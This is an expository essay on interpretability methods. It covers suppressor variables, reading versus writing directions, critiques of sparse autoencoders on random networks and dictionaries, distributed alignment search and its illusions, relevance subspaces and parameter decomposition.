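
### Reading a feature and writing it

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a very small example. One measurement channel records a signal s plus noise d, such as a heartbeat, and a second channel records only the noise:

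x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

A linear model with weights (1, −1) recovers the signal perfectly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. The second channel gets as much weight as the first, although it contains no signal. Such a channel is a suppressor variable, which helps a model only by cancelling noise in other channels.

A suppressor can even get a larger weight than the informative channel. In a second example, two classes differ on average only in the first channel. That channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second channel, the suppressor, has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the suppressor twice the weight of the first channel.

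Attribution methods also give suppressors nonzero scores. If s = 1 and d = 5, the input is (6, 5), and gradient times input gives scores of 6 and −5. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for how common methods behave in a two-dimensional case of this kind. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that methods with this behaviour cannot answer causal questions about the world. That seems right, but the score of −5 is still correct about the model, since setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 1 to 6. It would be a mistake to infer from this score that the second channel contains the signal. Haufe and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a surgeon who makes that inference about brain tissue before deciding where to cut.

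The signal enters the data along (1, 0), its writing direction, and the model recovers it with (1, −1), its reading direction. The noise has writing direction (1, 1) and reading direction (0, 1). Each reading direction is orthogonal to the other feature's writing direction, so the other feature does not affect the reading. A feature's reading and writing directions can coincide if all the writing directions are orthogonal, but in superposition the writing directions cannot all be orthogonal.

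Haufe and colleagues prove that an analyst can calculate writing directions from reading directions. If the columns of W are the reading directions and ŝ = Wᵀx holds the recovered features, the writing directions are the columns of

A = Σₓ W Σŝ⁻¹,

where Σₓ and Σŝ are the covariance matrices of x and ŝ. For a single feature, this is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the recovered feature. In the first example, with independent signal and noise, it gives (1, 0). The formula doesn't make the decomposition itself correct. If W extracts the wrong features, A only shows where those wrong features appear in the data.

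An SAE has both kinds of direction. Its encoder vector eᵢ reads latent i from the activation, and its atom dᵢ writes the latent into the reconstruction. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, therefore treat a latent as the pair instead of identifying it with the atom. But the model's later layers have reading directions of their own. A neuron with weights v that receives the reconstruction x̂ computes

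v · x̂ = v · b + Σᵢ fᵢ (v · dᵢ).

It responds to every active latent whose atom is not orthogonal to v, and SAE training does nothing to make v line up with just one atom.

### The argument in four premises

To get from "these activations are sparse in this dictionary" to "the model computes with these atoms", we need something like the following:

1. The activations are sparse because of what the network learned.
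2. The learned atoms describe them better than arbitrary atoms would.
3. No other dictionary does equally well.
4. Later layers read the strengths of these atoms, and not some other combinations.

Retraining an SAE with a new seed often produces different latents, so premise 3 is already in doubt. The other three need separate evidence.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. In one kind of copy, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and use the descriptions to recognize where each latent was active.

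In many settings, the random networks' latents scored about as well as the trained networks'. The gap narrowed as models grew. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the input. The same token then had a different vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

This control suggests where the sparsity comes from. Text is already sparse, because any given word is usually absent. If an embedding is a sparse sum of atoms, multiplying it by a random matrix M leaves an equally sparse sum:

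M (Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ) = Σᵢ fᵢ (M dᵢ).

In small experiments, random two-layer networks made word vectors easier to describe sparsely, even though nonlinearities could have destroyed this structure. Heap and colleagues do not settle how much of the effect comes from preserving sparsity and how much from creating it.

The trained and random networks had different kinds of latents, but the description scores did not reflect this. In random networks, most latents responded to one or a few tokens, such as "papers" or "small". In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these latents still had accurate descriptions. Two earlier comparisons, one with one-layer transformers and the other with transformers trained on chess, also distinguished trained from random networks.

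The SAEs may be accurately describing something a random network does compute, a scrambled copy of its input. Heap and colleagues accept that possibility, and they don't claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more. If so, a latent can be described accurately even in a network that has learned nothing, so an accurate description cannot establish premise 1.

### Dictionaries that have learned little

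*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 atoms. One baseline fixed the atoms at random directions and trained only the encoder. Another fixed the encoder and trained the atoms. The third let the atoms move, but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting directions at 0.8 or more.

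The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on three common tests. Their description scores were 0.87 against 0.90, and a classifier using a single latent reached 0.69 against 0.72. The third test swaps latents between two cities, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The baselines scored 0.73 on this test, and the trained SAEs scored 0.72.

These headline figures overstate how well random dictionaries perform. An atom that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any one direction orthogonal to that starting direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could still change the third baseline's atoms substantially. The city test gave 0.57 to 0.62 with completely fixed atoms and 0.72 to 0.74 with full training. In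 one SAE type, variance explained was 0.85 with full training, 0.79 with partly free atoms and 0.58 with fixed ones. Learned atoms therefore describe the activations better than random ones, as premise 2 requires.

The single-latent classifier is a weak test because, with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept. In one comparison, an SAE with completely fixed atoms and a fully trained SAE both scored 0.70.

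Korznikov and colleagues also built synthetic activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When all features were equally common, three of four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

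This test is hard because the usual condition for sparse recovery, n ≥ C k log(m/k), holds here only if C is slightly below 1. But TopK's near-perfect result shows that the features were recoverable when they were equally common, and the other SAEs' reconstruction errors did not show that these SAEs had missed the features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

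### SAEs against simple probes

If latents matched the concepts a model represents, a classifier restricted to a few relevant latents should need fewer training examples to detect those concepts and be harder to fool. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines from a language model's activations.

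They imagined a practitioner who tries several standard methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options changed the choice in 14 of 113 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. On average, SAE probes did not improve performance when examples were scarce or one class was rare. They did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when test data differed from training data.

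The latents' descriptions sometimes helped explain a failure. One probe for the phrase "living room" also had to work on text in a different language. Its eight latents included one for living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the probe's score by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With better baselines, Kantamneni and colleagues matched several other apparent advantages of SAEs. They also list a few successes from earlier work, including removing bias from a classifier, but each of those studies examined a single example.

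These results are stronger evidence against SAEs as practical detectors than against premise 4. An ordinary probe can use suppressors and the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so it may outperform an SAE probe even if the latents are real features. A successful SAE probe would not have established the premise either. Between about 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find many kinds of information in language models, but Barez and colleagues warn that the presence of information in a network supports only limited conclusions.

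### Animals and their attributes

A dictionary that describes the activations perfectly may still not suit every part of the model. Suppose a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace whose axes stand for attributes such as size and furriness. "Elephant" is a particular combination of the 50 attributes, but it is also a direction that a later neuron can read with one inner product.

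Some circuits might read the animal directions, for instance to recall what elephants eat. Others might read the attribute directions. A circuit that predicts allergies needs furriness, and the size direction might serve for houses as well as animals. One animal atom and a sum of 50 attribute atoms both describe the same activation exactly.

An SAE would tend to learn animal features, because each animal can then be represented with only one active latent. But a diagram of the model that uses animal features would connect the circuit that depends on size to all 1,000 animals. In a diagram that uses attributes, that circuit has one connection and the elephant circuit has 50.

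A dictionary with all 1,050 atoms doesn't solve the problem. Each of the two descriptions adds up to the whole activation, so using both at full strength gives twice the activation. Using both at half strength rebuilds it correctly, but no latent then has the value that a circuit reads. The elephant circuit would get half its input from the elephant latent and the other half from 50 attribute latents.

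One objection is that this model has no separate concept of an elephant, because it cannot represent an elephant without an elephant's usual attributes. On this view, the attributes are the real features and the animals are just common combinations of them. This is partly a dispute about the word "feature". Attributes and animals are both features in the functional sense, because later circuits depend on both. The model could also add "pink" to "elephant", and the circuits for each would still respond.

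The example shows that premise 4 can fail even when every feature is a direction, but not how often this happens. There is no obvious reason for different circuits to use the same dictionary, but nobody has measured how much their dictionaries differ in a real language model.

### Would a complete catalogue explain the model?

The strong feature hypothesis is that a model's activations consist entirely of features that each have their own direction and make sense in isolation. A large enough catalogue of latents would then describe the whole computation. There is good evidence for the much weaker claim that many features have directions, and SAEs can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false.

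Some variables may be impossible to understand in isolation. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count, which need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network has such a variable, the texts that activate the latent representing it may look unrelated, and an analyst would have to know the procedure to recognize the latent as a counter.

A network's weights can also implement a rule that its activations don't represent. In the modular addition network, the activations contain sines and cosines of the two numbers, but the trigonometric identities that combine them are in the weights, so no latent stands for the identities. A chess network might likewise apply the rule for how knights move without having a feature for it.

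Finally, finding a feature can leave unexplained how the network computes it. A latent for Arabic script shows that the network distinguishes Arabic, but not whether it uses only the alphabet or also grammar. A larger set of latents can even hide a rule, for instance by replacing separate latents for three colours and three shapes with nine latents for their combinations.

### Deleting and adding latents

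Changing a latent and running the rest of the model tests premise 4 directly. Ablation sets fᵢ to zero, which subtracts fᵢdᵢ from the activation. Steering adds a multiple of dᵢ. Neither method optimizes anything, so the result depends on which latents the analyst picks and what they compare them with.

Any change to the activation can affect the output. For a neuron with weights v, ablating latent i lowers the neuron's input by fᵢ(v · dᵢ), whether or not the model uses dᵢ as a single feature. If the latent for "labrador" has absorbed part of the "dog" direction, ablating it also removes some of "dog".

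Liu and Deng chose latents from the weights alone. They multiplied each encoder vector by the model's token embeddings to see which input words would activate the latent. They multiplied each atom by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every next token, to see which words it promotes. In two Gemma models, about a quarter of latents promoted a coherent group of words. In Llama-3.1-8B, latents in early layers mostly responded to input words, and those in late layers mostly predicted output words.

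They then ablated up to 100 of these latents per layer and measured how much the score of each latent's top word changed. For each one, they also ablated a comparison latent that was active at the same position and had an atom of matching length, but had no coherent group. The chosen latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Median effects were 0.8 to 7.1 for the chosen latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents.

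This difference is less impressive than it looks. Liu and Deng chose the latents because their atoms point towards certain words in the unembedding, so subtracting those atoms should lower those words' scores. Any direction chosen this way might do the same, even one that no SAE had found. The experiment shows that the effect survives the layers in between. A stronger control would use new directions equally well aligned with the same words.

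A second test is less exposed to this problem because it measures effects on attention. Liu and Deng used the weights to predict which latents strongly affect where the next layer's attention heads attend. Ablating these latents changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating comparison latents did. Many latents without a clear meaning in words may therefore still have a function in the model. Liu and Deng also cite AxBench, a benchmark in which even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering.

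### Rotations chosen by intervention

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the model's behaviour to choose the basis. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) start with a proposed algorithm and learn a rotation of a layer's activations. They run the network on two inputs, copy some rotated coordinates from one run into the other, rotate back and continue the second run. Training adjusts the rotation to make the output change as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions that produce the predicted output.

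They illustrate this with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs are both 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get h₁ and h₂, and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives hidden values (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). If h₁ held the first input, copying its value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run should change the output to "true". But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees recovers the inputs, and copying the first coordinate between runs in this basis gives (1, 1) and the output "true".

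On larger networks, DAS reached 100% accuracy in two tasks. One network received two pairs of objects and had to detect cases where the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. DAS found separate subspaces for the two comparisons, and Geiger and colleagues could not break these down into representations of the individual objects.

The other network judged whether one sentence implied another that differed in a single word, as "dog" implies "mammal". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word implies the second". Further analysis showed that the subspace encoded the identities of the two words. Copying those identities also copies the relation between the words, so the subspace could score perfectly without representing the relation itself.

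The size of the subspace matters because copying the whole layer would transfer anything the layer contains. The original method required searching for the right size by hand. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size during training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a further refinement, a separate subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

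Inactive directions can mislead DAS. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, p and q. The first varies with some property but doesn't affect later layers. Later layers do depend on q, but it is always 0. Replacing the component of (0, 0) along (1, 1)/√2 with that of (1, 0) gives (½, ½). The output changes because q is now ½, so the direction appears to carry the property to the output, even though the model never produces such an activation by itself. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this illusion in 2023.

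DAS also needs someone to propose the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first guesses what the network computes and then looks for where it does so. The score measures how well the network matches that guess, and another algorithm might score equally well. Sutter and colleagues showed that even random networks can score well if the maps can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

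### Subspaces chosen by relevance

Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), which Pattarawat Chormai and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no proposed algorithm. It uses attribution to decide which directions matter. Methods such as LRP give each neuron a relevance that we can write as its activation aⱼ times a factor cⱼ for how the rest of the network responds. The simplest version of the analysis finds the unit vector u that maximizes the average of

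(u · a)(u · c).

DRSA extends this to several subspaces and favours solutions in which different subspaces matter for different inputs. It can then split the heatmap for an image into several maps, each showing a different part of the evidence. Unlike an SAE, it can leave out a strong pattern in the activations that has no effect on the output.

But relevance depends both on what is present in the activations and on what the model reads from them. For a linear model, c is the weight vector w, and the best u bisects the angle between w and the average activation. Take the two channels from the beginning, with an average signal of 1 and average noise of 0. The average activation is (1, 0) and the weights are (1, −1), so u is about (0.92, −0.38). This is neither the signal's writing direction nor its reading direction. Its average relevance is 1.21, although the average output is 1, and the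 perpendicular direction gets −0.21.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for the parts of a computation in a network's weights. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first version in January 2025. It splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights, and favours simple components, only a few of which are needed for any one input.

Stochastic parameter decomposition, which followed later that year, writes each weight matrix as

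W = Σ_c w_c r_cᵀ,

so each component reads along r_c and writes along w_c. For every input, the method estimates how much each component matters, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies the component by a random number between that estimate and 1, and requires the output to stay nearly the same. An unimportant component must therefore be safe to remove completely or in part, and a penalty keeps the number of important ones low.

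Both methods recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks, including networks with superposition. They also avoid the difficulty with the animals, because their components have to add up to the weights, not to the activation. So one component can read "elephant" and another "size" without conflict.

The choice of components still depends on the data. Suppose a layer copies two coordinates unchanged. Its weight matrix can be written as the sum of one component that copies the first coordinate and one that copies the second, or as the sum of two components that copy the diagonal directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If only one coordinate is active at a time, the first pair is better because each input requires one component instead of two. If both coordinates vary freely on every input, both components are needed whichever pair is used, and neither the weights nor the inputs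 give a reason to prefer one pair.
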